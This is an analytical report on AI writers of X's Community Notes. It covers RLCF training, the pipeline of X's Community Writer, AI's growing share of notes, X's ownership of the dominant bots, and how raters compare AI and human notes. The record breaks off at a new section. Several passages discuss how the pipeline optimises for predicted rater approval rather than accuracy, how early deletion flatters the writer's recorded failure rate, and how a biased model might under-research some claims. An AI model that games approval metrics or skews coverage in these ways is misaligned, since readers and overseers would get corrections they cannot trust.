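RLCF adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. In the older method, a small group of people compares pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Training involves far more answers than the group could read, so the reward model scores them instead.

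In RLCF, Community Notes raters take the place of that small group. Li and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts how various types of rater would each rate a draft, rather than predicting the draft's final score directly. Software would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept, the helpfulness score that the bridging algorithm uses. Training would then push the writer towards drafts with a higher expected score.

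Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the global mean is 0.17 and raters fall into two camps with factors of +1 and −1. The reward model predicts that a one-sided draft would average 0.9 in the +1 camp and 0.3 in the −1 camp, while a balanced draft would average 0.7 in both. The one-sided draft has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.17 = 0.43 and the balanced one 0.7 − 0.17 = 0.53, so RLCF favours the balanced draft. If 80% of raters belonged to the +1 camp, the one-sided draft would have higher raw approval (78% against 70%), so a writer trained on raw approval would learn to write drafts that suit the larger camp.

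The design resembles that of *Supernotes* (De et al., 2024), which combined existing notes on a post into a single note with wider appeal. Its model predicts how a particular rater would rate a note from the note's content and the rater's profile. For each candidate note, the system draws a random jury of raters, predicts each juror's rating, and finds the note intercept that best fits the predictions.

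Predicting individual ratings also gives a reward model much more training data, because ratings far outnumber notes and most notes are never classified as helpful or not helpful.

The Supernotes system also discards any candidate that fails a separate check against principles of good fact-checking. The RLCF reward has no such check, although Li and colleagues suggested that later work could train models to verify sources. When X launched the API, it claimed that feedback from ratings could help AI writers deliver "increasingly accurate, less biased, and broadly helpful information", as The Week reported. RLCF directly trains only for broad helpfulness, so any gain in accuracy depends on what raters prefer.

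### The risk of bland notes

Li and colleagues warned that a model trained only to maximise its predicted score would quickly settle on "a safe, bland optimum". AI notes would converge on one inoffensive style, which they called homogenisation. Once a model has found a style that usually works, trying another risks a lower reward, so training discourages experiments. The researchers also feared that this style would crowd out more expressive writing by humans.

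If every AI note were alike, the system would stop finding better ways to correct a post. For example, if every AI note on a doctored photograph linked to a news report, nobody would learn whether raters preferred a note that pointed to the altered part of the picture. This is a bigger problem than repetitiveness, which readers might not mind as long as the notes were correct.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues suggested an extra reward for notes that use a new style or a different approach to framing or research. The model could use human notes as examples. They also suggested grouping nearly identical notes on a post and showing raters only a small, varied selection.

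The paper doesn't determine how much to reward novelty. If the reward is too small, the model would still converge on one style, and if it is too large, the model would write odd notes that raters reject. Rewarding novelty also doesn't make notes more accurate, since a false claim can be framed in a new way.

According to De and colleagues, X's Collaborative Notes system rejects drafts that are "stylistically unusual" and drafts that score poorly on an LLM's estimate of their accuracy. If a draft fails, Grok can try again up to ten times.

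### How the Community Writer picks a post

Miller and colleagues describe the Community Writer as it was from 2 to 29 June 2026, when the team paused updates to measure a stable system. Suppose that during those weeks someone posts an old flood video and claims it was filmed in a city that day. A few users ask Grok whether the claim is true, and the post enters the XXL feed.

The Community Writer fetches the post and runs the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that estimates how likely the post is to get a Helpful note from any writer. Its inputs include the post's views, likes, replies and reposts, adjusted for the post's age, and the author's followers and past record of notes. It also uses the post's language and a numerical summary of its text. X trained the model on earlier posts from the same feeds to predict whether each one later got a Helpful note.

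The model gives a post a high score if it resembles posts that were popular enough to attract about ten ratings and whose notes won approval from both sides. It doesn't check whether the post is true. A false claim that divides raters will probably score poorly, even if the evidence against it is strong.

The filter is strictest for posts with the least demand for a note. It doesn't apply to the Small feed, but it passes only 54% of posts in the XL feed and 17% in the XXL feed. In the XXL feed, it also removes almost a quarter of the posts on which humans wrote Helpful notes. Some of these posts get another chance when they move into smaller feeds.

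Posts that pass go into queues. The Community Writer starts with the smallest feeds and the highest predictions, and takes the newest post in each queue first, so older posts wait if it falls behind.

### Research and drafting

Two language models then research the flood post separately. One is Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model, and the other is CN Grok, a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X, open links and retrieve images. Either can stop without writing a note if it finds no need for one or no adequate sources.

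Grok 4.20 has detailed instructions to consider whether the post is misleading and whether readers would value a correction, then to make its note convincing, concise, objective and well sourced. CN Grok needs only brief instructions because its training has shaped how it writes notes. It also receives the sources users most often suggested when requesting a note. These are links to other X posts, which might lead it to the original flood video.

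Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok's training only in general terms, saying it used "inputs about what people previously found helpful" to improve the model's research, judgment and presentation. They don't mention a reward model, predictions for different types of rater or a reward for novelty. X may have used RLCF as Li and colleagues proposed it, or a simpler method, such as training on examples of Helpful notes.

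Each model writes up to three drafts, and the Community Writer keeps each model's highest-scoring draft on the ClaimOpinion model. If a model's drafts differ only by chance, the best of three will score higher, on average, than 75% of the drafts the model might have written. This selection is mild, but it happens on every post, and the Community Writer can discard a draft with a stronger source in favor of one with a more neutral tone.

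### The rejectors

The selected drafts go through several filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors.

The Helpfulness Rejector is another specially trained version of Grok. It predicts whether a note is likely to reach Helpful status on the post it was written for, and the Community Writer runs it five times on each draft. Drafts for posts in the Small feed face a lower bar than drafts for posts in the XXL feed, because more users have asked for notes on the Small feed's posts.

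This rejector can search the web and open the note's sources, so it may catch some factual errors. But X trained it to predict whether a note will earn Helpful status. If it found the kind of error that raters usually miss, the most accurate prediction would still be that the note will earn that status.

The Recent Context Rejector is meant to stop the Community Writer from repeating recent mistakes. It receives the writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and the 100 latest that raters rejected or that the writer deleted because of their ratings. It is instructed to reject a draft only if the draft shares a specific, identifiable pattern with the failures. All the examples are the writer's own notes because X publishes the status of other notes after a 48-hour delay. In June, the writer gained Helpful notes on roughly 130 posts a day, so the 100 successes probably covered less than a day. The rejector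 can therefore respond to a change in raters' preferences long before X retrains CN Grok.

The Screenshot Rejector checks notes on posts that contain images or video. It compares a screenshot of the post with full-page screenshots of the note's sources. For a video, it uses frames from several points. If the note claims that the flood video is old, a source must contain exactly the same footage. A news report about a similar flood a few years ago wouldn't be enough.

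A draft that passes this check the first time goes through. If it fails, the Community Writer runs the check three more times, and the draft must pass all three. If the results are independent, a draft with a 90% chance of passing each check would get through 97% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would get through 21% of the time. The repeats therefore mostly help good drafts that failed by chance, since a bad draft that passes the first check by chance isn't checked again.

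The Revision Rejector applies only when the Community Writer rewrites a note that it has already published.

If drafts from both models survive, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts in June, it could submit Grok 4.20's as well. This would allow a fair comparison of the two models, but Miller and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

The figures for June show how much the writer discards before raters see anything:

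| Posts at each stage, 2–29 June 2026 | Small feed | XXL feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the feed | 11,995 | 682,889 |
| Passed the Notable Post Model | 11,995 (no filter) | 116,649 |
| Had no Community Writer note yet | 8,613 | 116,599 |
| Received a draft | 6,938 | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted | 1,969 | 8,981 |
| Gained a Helpful note | 206 | 946 |

In the XXL feed, the writer submitted notes on 12% of the posts for which it had a draft. About one post in 720 from that feed got a Helpful note at this stage. The success rate among posts with a submitted note was 10.5% in both feeds, because the stricter thresholds offset the weaker demand in the XXL feed.

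### Which steps check the evidence?

Some parts of the Community Writer examine sources, but most predict approval:

| Component | What it learns from ratings | What evidence it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Which posts get Helpful notes | None |
| Grok 4.20 | Nothing directly | Its own research |
| CN Grok | What people have found helpful | Its own research and users' suggested links |
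| ClaimOpinion model | Which notes raters tend to approve | None |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Which notes reach Helpful status | Web searches and the note's sources |
| Recent Context Rejector | Which recent notes succeeded or failed | None beyond those examples |
| Screenshot Rejector | Nothing directly | Screenshots of the post and sources |
| Revision Rejector | Nothing directly | The sourcing in the old and new notes |
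| Deletion Model | Which early ratings precede failure | None |

The Screenshot Rejector is the only component whose main purpose is to compare a note with its sources. It can catch notes that claim a picture is old or from somewhere else without proof that it is the same picture, which is a common and serious mistake. But it doesn't cover text-only posts.

For those posts, accuracy depends mostly on the model that writes the note. Suppose Grok misreads a table in a government report and writes a calm, relevant note with the wrong unemployment figure. ClaimOpinion can't detect the error. The Helpfulness Rejector could open the report and find it, but its training rewards rejecting the note only if raters are likely to notice the error too. Adding a separate model trained to check whether the cited page supports the note would address this more directly.

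A model that can search for evidence, and decline to write a note when it finds too little, should still make fewer errors than one that writes from memory. But Miller and colleagues don't measure the notes' accuracy, so we can't tell from their success rates how well the AI writer's research works.

### Revising and deleting notes

If raters haven't given the Community Writer's note on the flood video Helpful status an hour after it is published, the writer repeats the research and drafting. It can do so again after three hours. The Revision Rejector compares the new note with the old one. Additions should contribute a new claim, a better source or a stronger argument, and cuts should make the note more concise, focused or correct. The rejector also adjusts its score for how similar the two texts are, ignoring links.

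Few revisions gain Helpful status. In June, the writer drafted new notes for 35,993 posts and submitted them for 1,363, of which 78 gained that status. Miller and colleagues don't describe giving the writing models the old note's ratings, so a revision may be a fresh attempt rather than a response to criticism.

The writer can also return to a post if it hasn't published a note on it. If it first processed the post within 45 minutes of the post going up, it waits another 45 minutes and runs the Notable Post Model again. By then, users may have engaged more with the post or suggested sources. These second attempts produced Helpful notes on 58 posts in June.

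The Deletion Model monitors the ratings on published notes. Every 60 seconds, the Community Writer fetches X's latest counts of ratings and tags from raters of each viewpoint. The counts show whether three "not helpful" ratings came from raters of one viewpoint or several, but not who gave them.

The Deletion Model uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these counts into a probability. It also includes combinations of counts, so it can treat rejection by both sides differently from rejection by one. When a note has three or four ratings, the writer deletes it only if the model is highly confident that it will fail. Once a note has five ratings, the writer uses a standard threshold.

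X trained the model on up to ten snapshots of each past note, taken during the note's first 30 ratings. In operation, the model often has to judge notes with only a few ratings, and complete records alone would have taught it to judge notes with many.

Deletion spares raters notes that are likely to fail. However, the Deletion Model's predictions improve as ratings arrive, and three ratings are little evidence. The Community Writer uses less caution in judging that a note has failed than X's scoring system, with its 30-minute wait, uses in judging that one has succeeded. If the first raters were hostile to an accurate note, as DiResta's often are on vaccines, the Deletion Model could withdraw it before more sympathetic raters saw it.

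A deletion can also affect later notes, because the deleted note joins the recent failures that the Recent Context Rejector uses. An accurate note deleted by mistake therefore becomes an example of what to avoid. Nobody can rate it after deletion, so the writer gets no evidence that it might have succeeded. If this happened often, the Community Writer would avoid certain subjects as well as certain styles.

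This effect has some limits, because the rejector should act only on specific patterns and the writer uses two models with different instructions. But Miller and colleagues don't describe any reward for novelty. It is reasonable to expect a system that selects for predicted approval this many times to make the writer's notes more alike, but the researchers don't measure whether this has happened.

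### How deletion changes the record

The Deletion Model can remove a note before it has enough ratings to receive Not Helpful status. Early deletion therefore lowers the recorded Not Helpful rate even if the writer's notes are no better.

Suppose a writer publishes 100 notes. If it left them all up, 10 would become Helpful, 9 would become Not Helpful and 81 would stay undecided. If it instead deletes 8 of the notes that would have become Not Helpful and 12 that would have stayed undecided, its recorded Not Helpful rate falls from 9% to 1%, although it wrote the same notes.

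Miller and colleagues adjust for this by counting a note as "low quality" if it received Not Helpful status or its author deleted it. In the example, this gives a low-quality rate of 21%. This rate better reflects how often the writer's notes were deleted or rejected, but it overstates how many raters would have rejected, because it includes the 12 deleted notes that would have remained undecided.

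They also simulate what would have happened if every other writer had used the Deletion Model, by applying it to the past ratings of those writers' notes. This makes the comparison more even. The simulation also has an advantage they don't discuss. Most of the other writers' notes stayed up, so later ratings of those notes can show which simulated deletions would have been mistakes, which can't be learned from the Community Writer's own deleted notes.

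Miller and colleagues also adjust for notes that few people rated by repeating the comparison with only "stable" notes. A note is stable if it has a verdict, its author deleted it, or it has enough ratings for a verdict to be possible. A note that the Community Writer deletes after three ratings therefore counts as stable, while an undeleted human note with three ratings doesn't. This rule adds failures to the Community Writer's total, so it probably makes the writer look slightly worse.

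Deletion also affects measures of efficiency. According to Miller and colleagues, 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes go to notes that become Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by top writers. Deleting failing notes raises the Community Writer's percentage because those notes stop collecting ratings. The percentage is therefore a good measure of how well the writer uses raters' time, but it doesn't reliably show how well it writes.

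### What can outsiders copy?

SpaceXAI, the company that employs the Community Notes team and develops Grok, has released the Community Writer's code under a licence that lets others reuse it. The release includes the prompts for the writing models and the rejectors, and the code for training the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model. Miller and colleagues don't mention a release of CN Grok or the trained Helpfulness Rejector.

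They emphasise that the Community Writer uses only the public API and follows the same admission and quota rules as other AI writers, so it operates on roughly equal terms with them. Those equal terms do not extend to training, because X restricts what developers may do with its data. In its developer agreement, X (2025) forbids them to use its API or content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". Its pay-per-use agreement contains the same ban.

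Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, dates the restriction to 4 June 2025 and suggests that X wanted to protect the competitive value of its posts. In a proposal published the same month, Li and colleagues described the public notes and ratings as a "unique testbed" for new ways of training models, but the ban may prevent outsiders from taking the most obvious approach, which is to train models on that data.

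The ban's exact reach is uncertain because the agreement doesn't define a foundation or frontier model. It defines X's content broadly, to include data that X provides through the API or "by any other means authorized by X". This probably covers the notes and ratings that Community Notes publishes every day. The closest equivalent to CN Grok would be a large open model fine-tuned on Helpful notes, and a developer who made one would therefore probably break the ban.

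Small, specialised models are probably safer. The Deletion Model is a logistic regression, which is not normally considered a foundation model. ClaimOpinion is a harder case because it is based on DistilRoBERTa, a small general language model that developers adapt to particular tasks. X publishes the code for training ClaimOpinion, which suggests that it doesn't object to this use, but the agreement contains no explicit exception for it. Mahadevan reports "light fine-tuning of an open-source model" for his bot. Whether the ban would apply depends on the data he used and the kind of model he trained.

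Outsiders can also learn from ratings without training a model. They can write instructions for a commercial model, as Young did, and add examples of notes that raters approved or rejected, as the Recent Context Rejector does. A new writer has to qualify for access to live ratings before it can use them as the Deletion Model does.

*Better with Experience* (2026) describes a more elaborate method for writing notes on health. Its agent, EvoNote, extracts strategies from earlier attempts and reuses them on later posts, without changing the underlying model. The paper's benchmark contains 1,200 health posts, divided equally among text, images and video. GPT-4.1 checks whether a note's evidence is relevant, then whether the note represents that evidence correctly. It assesses whether the style is helpful only if the note passes both checks.

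## How much of Community Notes does AI now write, and who runs the writers?

AI now writes more than half of the notes the public sees on X, up from almost none in September 2025. Most of these notes come from accounts that X runs.

### From almost none to half

AI's share of Community Notes depends on whether one counts all proposed notes or only those rated Helpful. In R Street Institute's *New R Street Study* of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, AI accounts wrote 31,464, or 7.4%. Raters approved AI notes more often than human ones, so AI's share of Helpful notes over the same period was higher, at about 14%. Both averages include a very slow start, so neither is a good estimate of AI's share by March.

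Mantzarlis (2025) reported in Indicator on 18 November, in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, that the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 notes since 1 September, more than twice as many as any other contributor. Of these, 174 had reached Helpful status, compared with 105 for the most successful human. There were then eight labelled AI accounts, including this one, and Mantzarlis judged that they weren't replacing humans "yet".

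In February 2026, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) used *Briefing* to launch Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, a free dashboard that charts the number and share of Helpful notes written by AI contributors. Mantzarlis predicted that AI's share would reach 50% by December. It reached 50% in May, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's community notes*. The table adds winter figures from Indicator's *Grok, is this true*.

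| Period | AI share of Helpful notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, to early November | 5–10% a day | Columbia Journalism Review |
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | About 18% | Indicator |
| Early February 2026 | 22.9% (seven-day average) | Silverman and Mantzarlis |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3% (eight accounts) | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | 52% (Community Writer only) | Miller and colleagues |

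The last two figures are minimums because each leaves out some AI writers. The June figure also excludes Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts. None of these counts can identify people who use a chatbot to help write notes under their own names, as Li and colleagues expected some to do.

Automated note-writing also predates the API. A study by the research group DDIA, described in Fortune (2025), found that the most prolific English-language contributor between 2021 and March 2025 was a bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams. It submitted more than 43,000 notes, but only 3.1% went live. Columbia Journalism Review counted only notes from the official API, so its figures would not include notes from an account like this.

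### Speed and views

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Its Helpful notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes, so on average they got about 13% more views each than those by other writers.

Miller and colleagues attribute the extra views to speed. On posts where both the Community Writer and another writer had proposed a note that wasn't later deleted, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, and 95% of the time when the other writer was an AI. The previous winter, humans had usually proposed notes before Li and Bakker's bot did. The XXL feed probably explains much of the difference, since it delivers posts hours earlier than the feeds most other AI writers use.

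Speed may not explain all the extra views, however. X's feeds favour popular posts, and the roughly 24,000 posts a day in the XXL feed get 8.1% of all post views on X. A writer that works from these feeds will tend to put its notes on widely seen posts even if it isn't especially quick.

The 60% figure also leaves out posts where only an AI or only a human wrote a note. If people see an AI note and decide not to write their own, the post is excluded even though the AI was first. The AI's true lead could therefore be larger, depending on how often AI notes discourage human ones.

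### Are AI notes additional, or do they replace human ones?

X argues that AI adds to human work, citing first an 86% rise in the average number of Helpful notes per day, from humans and AI together, between the four weeks to 1 September 2025 and the four weeks to 20 September 2026. The real increase may be slightly larger, because Miller and colleagues checked the notes' status on 21 September 2026, when some of the newest probably hadn't been decided yet.

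They also looked at who had proposed notes on the posts that had a Helpful note in June. They report that 42% of these posts had no human proposal, 30% had no AI proposal, and 41% had no Helpful AI note. The rest of the breakdown follows from those figures:

| Who proposed notes on the post | Share of posts with a Helpful note |
|---|---|
| AI only | 42% |
| Both, and an AI note became Helpful | 17% |
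| Both, but only a human note became Helpful | 11% |
| Humans only | 30% |

Although the AI writers produce many notes, they proposed none on the posts in that 30%, which is good evidence that humans still matter. According to the paper, human notes often do well on fast-moving topics and on topics that need "nuanced awareness".

The 42% is harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues infer that people who saw the AI note were satisfied with it and felt no need to write their own, but they measured only the absence of a human note. Perhaps nobody would have written one anyway, and the AI note was a pure gain. It may instead have replaced a note that somebody was about to write, in which case readers may have seen a correction sooner, but the total number of notes did not increase.

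Nobody seems to have published a series of human-written note counts that runs through the summer of 2026, but the available totals allow a rough estimate. In June the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts and had Helpful notes on 3,637. These made up 41% of proposals and 52% of Helpful notes, so we can estimate how many notes everyone else wrote and compare that with R Street Institute's human totals for the preceding autumn and winter.

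| Notes per day (estimates) | Humans, September 2025 to March 2026 | Everyone except the Community Writer, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1,850 | 2,060 |
| Helpful | 165 | 120 |

The June column includes notes by other AI writers, so the human figures for that month must be lower. The calculation also assumes one Community Writer note per post, and the two sources may treat deleted notes differently. Even so, the estimates indicate that the number of human notes that became Helpful fell by about a quarter or more. They don't suggest that people had stopped proposing notes by June.

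The 86% growth figure also suggests a fall, though a smaller one. If the Community Writer still had 52% of Helpful notes in September 2026, everyone else, again including other AI writers, produced 48% of a total 1.86 times as large as the year before. That is 0.89 times the old total, a fall of 11%.

People may therefore be writing about as many notes as before, but with less success. This is likely happening on the 17% of posts where humans had proposed a note but an AI note became Helpful. The earlier note has more time to collect ratings, and once it appears under the post, raters have less reason to rate another.

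Human participation was already falling before AI writers arrived, so they are not the only possible cause of the decline. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* found that the number of people writing notes each month mostly declined during 2025. Only 29% of those who began writing in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. Indicator later wrote that AI notes masked a "gentle decline" in the programme.

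Grok's public replies are another possible explanation. A user who doubts a post can ask Grok about it and get an answer almost at once, without writing a note or waiting for raters. Indicator cites a working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who found 447,083 posts asking Grok to check other posts between March and September 2025. They estimated almost 1.4 million requests when they included other wordings and a second chatbot, Perplexity. Some of those users might otherwise have written notes, though most had probably never written one.

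Replacing a human note with an equally good and faster AI note doesn't harm readers. The greater risk is that human writers will leave, because only they covered the 30% of posts that AI writers missed. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* points out that little is known about why people volunteer to write corrections that the public will probably never see. Miller and colleagues suggest that contributors enjoy rating a note that goes on to appear, which may keep them in the programme. By the same reasoning, writers whose notes appear less often may lose interest. Li and Bakker say that AI's effect on human participation still needs study. X could test it by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting how many people write notes there.

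### Who runs the bots?

BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reported that when X announced the API in July 2025, it invited developers anywhere to sign up and use any technology. For a time, the bots seemed to belong to a small number of outsiders. In May 2026, Indicator wrote that power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street Institute's announcement of its study in June said that "small-scale operators" ran the most productive AI writers in its data.

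In October 2026, DiResta reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts, and its public code lists them.

R Street Institute's statement may have been true of the period it studied, which ended in March. AI's share of Helpful notes more than doubled between early February and May, and X's accounts could have produced much of that growth. People can also easily mistake who owns an AI writer, because the public data lists contributors under randomly assigned aliases, such as Zesty Walnut Grackle, that don't identify the operator. Li and Bakker wrote in April that AI notes came from a small number of largely unobservable operators. They cite Gong and Wu's 2026 paper on these accounts, *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes*.

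By June, X was responsible for most AI notes by any reasonable count. Of the posts with a Helpful note, 59% had one from an AI writer, and X's Community Writer alone wrote 52% of all Helpful notes. The first figure counts posts and the second counts notes, so they don't give an exact ratio, but they suggest that the independent AI writers together contributed only a small fraction.

Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer has several accounts so that X can test new features and models without disrupting the main system. Having several accounts also lets it publish more notes. It wrote notes on about 40,000 posts in 28 days, or about 1,430 a day, and the maximum quota is 500 a day. If that limit applies to each account separately, as the rules imply, X needed at least three accounts to write that many. Other developers may also run several accounts, and each account must earn its own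 quota.

Human note-writing was always uneven, too. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites research in which the top 10% of contributors wrote about 58% of notes. Among notes that became Helpful in 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third and the top 7.5% wrote half, according to Indicator. But those authors were many separate people with different interests and political views, whereas the Community Writer's accounts share an owner and its two writing models are both versions of Grok.

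### How open is the system?

X responds to concerns about this concentration by saying that its writer has no special privileges. According to Miller and colleagues, the writer follows the same rules as its rivals, has public code, and runs separately from the company's internal infrastructure.

These are substantial reasons to call the system open, since anyone can enter and outsiders have done so. Miller and colleagues also call the API "decentralised", but that word describes who writes the AI notes much less well. Outsiders can read the code but can't confirm that X runs exactly that version. X also sets the quotas, fills the feeds and builds the scoring system. It can train Grok on Community Notes data in ways that its developer agreement probably forbids for competitors. The Community Writer could therefore have a large advantage even if it follows every public rule.

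Keith Coleman, who oversees the programme, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number that appear. Raters must approve each of those notes, but the number that appear also depends on how many are proposed, and the Community Writer proposes far more than any volunteer could.

Social Media Today raised a more serious worry in July 2025, when it wondered whether X would allow AI fact-checks that contradicted Elon Musk's opinions. When X later introduced Collaborative Notes, the site's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* noted that Musk had said he was working to make Grok "less woke". It also listed false statements Grok had made about the Holocaust, a terrorist attack in France and Musk himself.

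Raters provide some protection against slanted notes from Grok, because people on both sides still have to approve them, but raters can do nothing about notes that Grok never writes. A model with a political bias could research some people's false claims less thoroughly or conclude too readily that their posts needed no correction, and raters would see only that there was no note. Reading the prompts might not reveal such a bias, because it could come from the model's training.

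The Straits Times reported that NewsGuard's October 2026 study found at least four false claims by Musk about the midterm elections, none of which carried a note. This doesn't show that X steered its Community Writer away from him. Notes on election claims often fail to win approval from both sides, whoever writes them, and volunteers could also propose notes. A better test would use X's published list of accounts to check whether the Community Writer had proposed notes on those posts, and how often it did so on comparable false claims by Musk's opponents.

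Li and colleagues expected human writers to help expose such problems by writing about subjects that AI writers overlooked. Volunteers have also used notes in ways the designers didn't plan, such as flagging spam and crediting the original creators of copied posts. If enough volunteers leave, fewer human notes will show what the Community Writer has missed.

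## Do raters prefer AI notes to human ones?

Raters seem to prefer AI notes, but only slightly. Between September 2025 and March 2026, AI notes were twice as likely as human notes to reach Helpful status, but much of that gap probably comes from which posts AI writers choose to write notes on. When the same person rates an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings are usually identical.

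### A test on the live platform

The most detailed evidence comes from Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, all in English. Humans wrote 1,332 notes on those posts, although only 814 posts had notes of both kinds. The researchers left out notes by other AI writers and analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. These raters were ordinary contributors using the site, whereas earlier studies had tested AI fact-checks on benchmarks or on recruited participants, who may give the answers they think a researcher wants.

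The writer used two models. Grok-4-fast, a version of X's model, searched the web and X for evidence about each post. It was instructed to look for sources from the left, centre and right, and to check the replies for signs that the post was a joke. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, then determined whether the post needed a note. It classified 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead and found too little evidence on another 6.9%. For the rest, it wrote a note, which had to pass checks on its links, length and ClaimOpinion score. The writer had no access to the notes that others had proposed, so it couldn't borrow from them.

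### Why the raw result favours humans

AI and human notes had almost the same average helpfulness scores (0.25 for AI and 0.24 for humans). A larger share of human notes reached Helpful status (18.0%, compared with 13.1% of AI notes), but raters also rejected a larger share of them (4.1%, compared with 1.1%).

Human notes led in large part because most were submitted earlier and had more time to collect ratings. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. About 30% of the AI notes had fewer than ten ratings, compared with 14% of the human notes. In practice, a note with so few ratings cannot reach Helpful status.

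Shrinkage also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. By the rough formula used earlier, a note that would otherwise score 0.46 gets 0.42 after 51 ratings, which is enough for Helpful status, but only 0.37 after 22.

Li and Bakker tried to remove this effect by comparing only notes with a minimum number of ratings, and then only notes written at about the same time:

| Notes compared | AI: Helpful | Human: Helpful | AI: Not Helpful | Human: Not Helpful |
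|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% | 22.8% | 2.1% | 6.0% |

The fairest of these comparisons is between notes written within an hour of each other, because neither side had much of a head start and both collected a similar number of ratings. Human notes lead that comparison by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance with only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones.

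Comparisons that require a minimum number of ratings are less reliable, because how many ratings a note gets depends partly on how popular the post is, and many of the AI notes were on posts where no human wrote one. Among posts with both kinds of note, again requiring at least 30 ratings, 23.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes were Helpful. That difference could also be due to chance.

With similar exposure, AI notes reached Helpful status about as often as human notes. In every comparison, AI notes were less likely to end up as Not Helpful, which suggests that the AI writer produced fewer bad notes rather than more excellent ones.

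### What individual ratings show

A note's status depends on how many ratings it has, so Li and Bakker based their main analysis on individual ratings. They scored "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Their model predicts each rating from the rater's factor and whether an AI wrote the note, and it allows for differences between notes and for raters who are generally lenient or strict.

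For a rater at the political centre, the model predicts an average rating of 0.785 for a human note and 0.104 more for an AI note. The advantage changes with the rater's factor, *f*, which is negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones:

*AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²*

The squared term makes the advantage shrink towards both extremes, and the middle term makes it shrink faster on the right. A rater at −0.5 rates AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while a rater at +0.5 rates them only 0.01 higher. The advantage reaches zero at about −1.0 on the left and +0.55 on the right, and beyond those points the model predicts a preference for human notes. These crossing points are only rough because they depend on the assumption that the advantage follows this curve.

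The researchers also sorted raters into three groups, using −0.15 and +0.15 as the boundaries, and fitted a simpler version of the model:

| Raters | Average share of "helpful" ratings, AI notes | Average share of "helpful" ratings, human notes | AI advantage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

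Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum. The percentages support this, but the model shows almost no advantage for AI notes among right-leaning raters. The two measures differ partly because the percentages weight every note equally, no matter how few people rated it, while the model uses individual ratings and adjusts for each rater's habits.

In the earlier two-camp example, an extra 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right would raise a note's score by only about 0.05.

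The size of the advantage also depends on how the model handles differences between posts. It falls to 0.066 when the model adjusts for each post instead of each note, and is 0.096 when the researchers use only posts with both kinds of note. All these estimates favour AI notes, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

The advantage was largest on health and medicine (0.170) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.145), where good sources are plentiful. On posts about AI-generated content, which the writer had no specialised tools for detecting, it was 0.031, too small to distinguish from zero. DiResta reports that raters are hostile to her bot's vaccine notes. This is consistent with the health result if raters are just as hostile to human notes on vaccines. On posts with both kinds of note, the health advantage falls to 0.117, which could be due to chance.

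### The same raters on the same post

In another analysis, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then recalculated the helpfulness scores. This prevents a note from scoring higher just because it reached friendlier raters. The restriction left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts.

AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, and human notes averaged 0.18. Adjusting for differences between posts reduced the gap to 0.019, which is statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 a note needs for Helpful status. All the scores were low because each note had only about eight ratings left. 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have reached Helpful status, and that difference could be due to chance.

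The most direct comparison uses cases in which the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The researchers found 21,978 such cases. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of them. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%, so the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the cases that weren't ties.

People who rate two notes the same may still prefer one, because there are only three possible ratings. Someone who finds both notes good will mark both helpful, even if one is clearly better. But the algorithm receives only these ratings, so a preference that doesn't change a rating can't help a note appear.

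AI notes may have no advantage on the scores the platform uses. When every post counted equally, the AI note scored higher in 46.4% of pairs, and the average difference was almost zero. This comparison doesn't correct for late submission, so it probably understates how well AI notes would do with equal exposure.

### What raters liked and disliked

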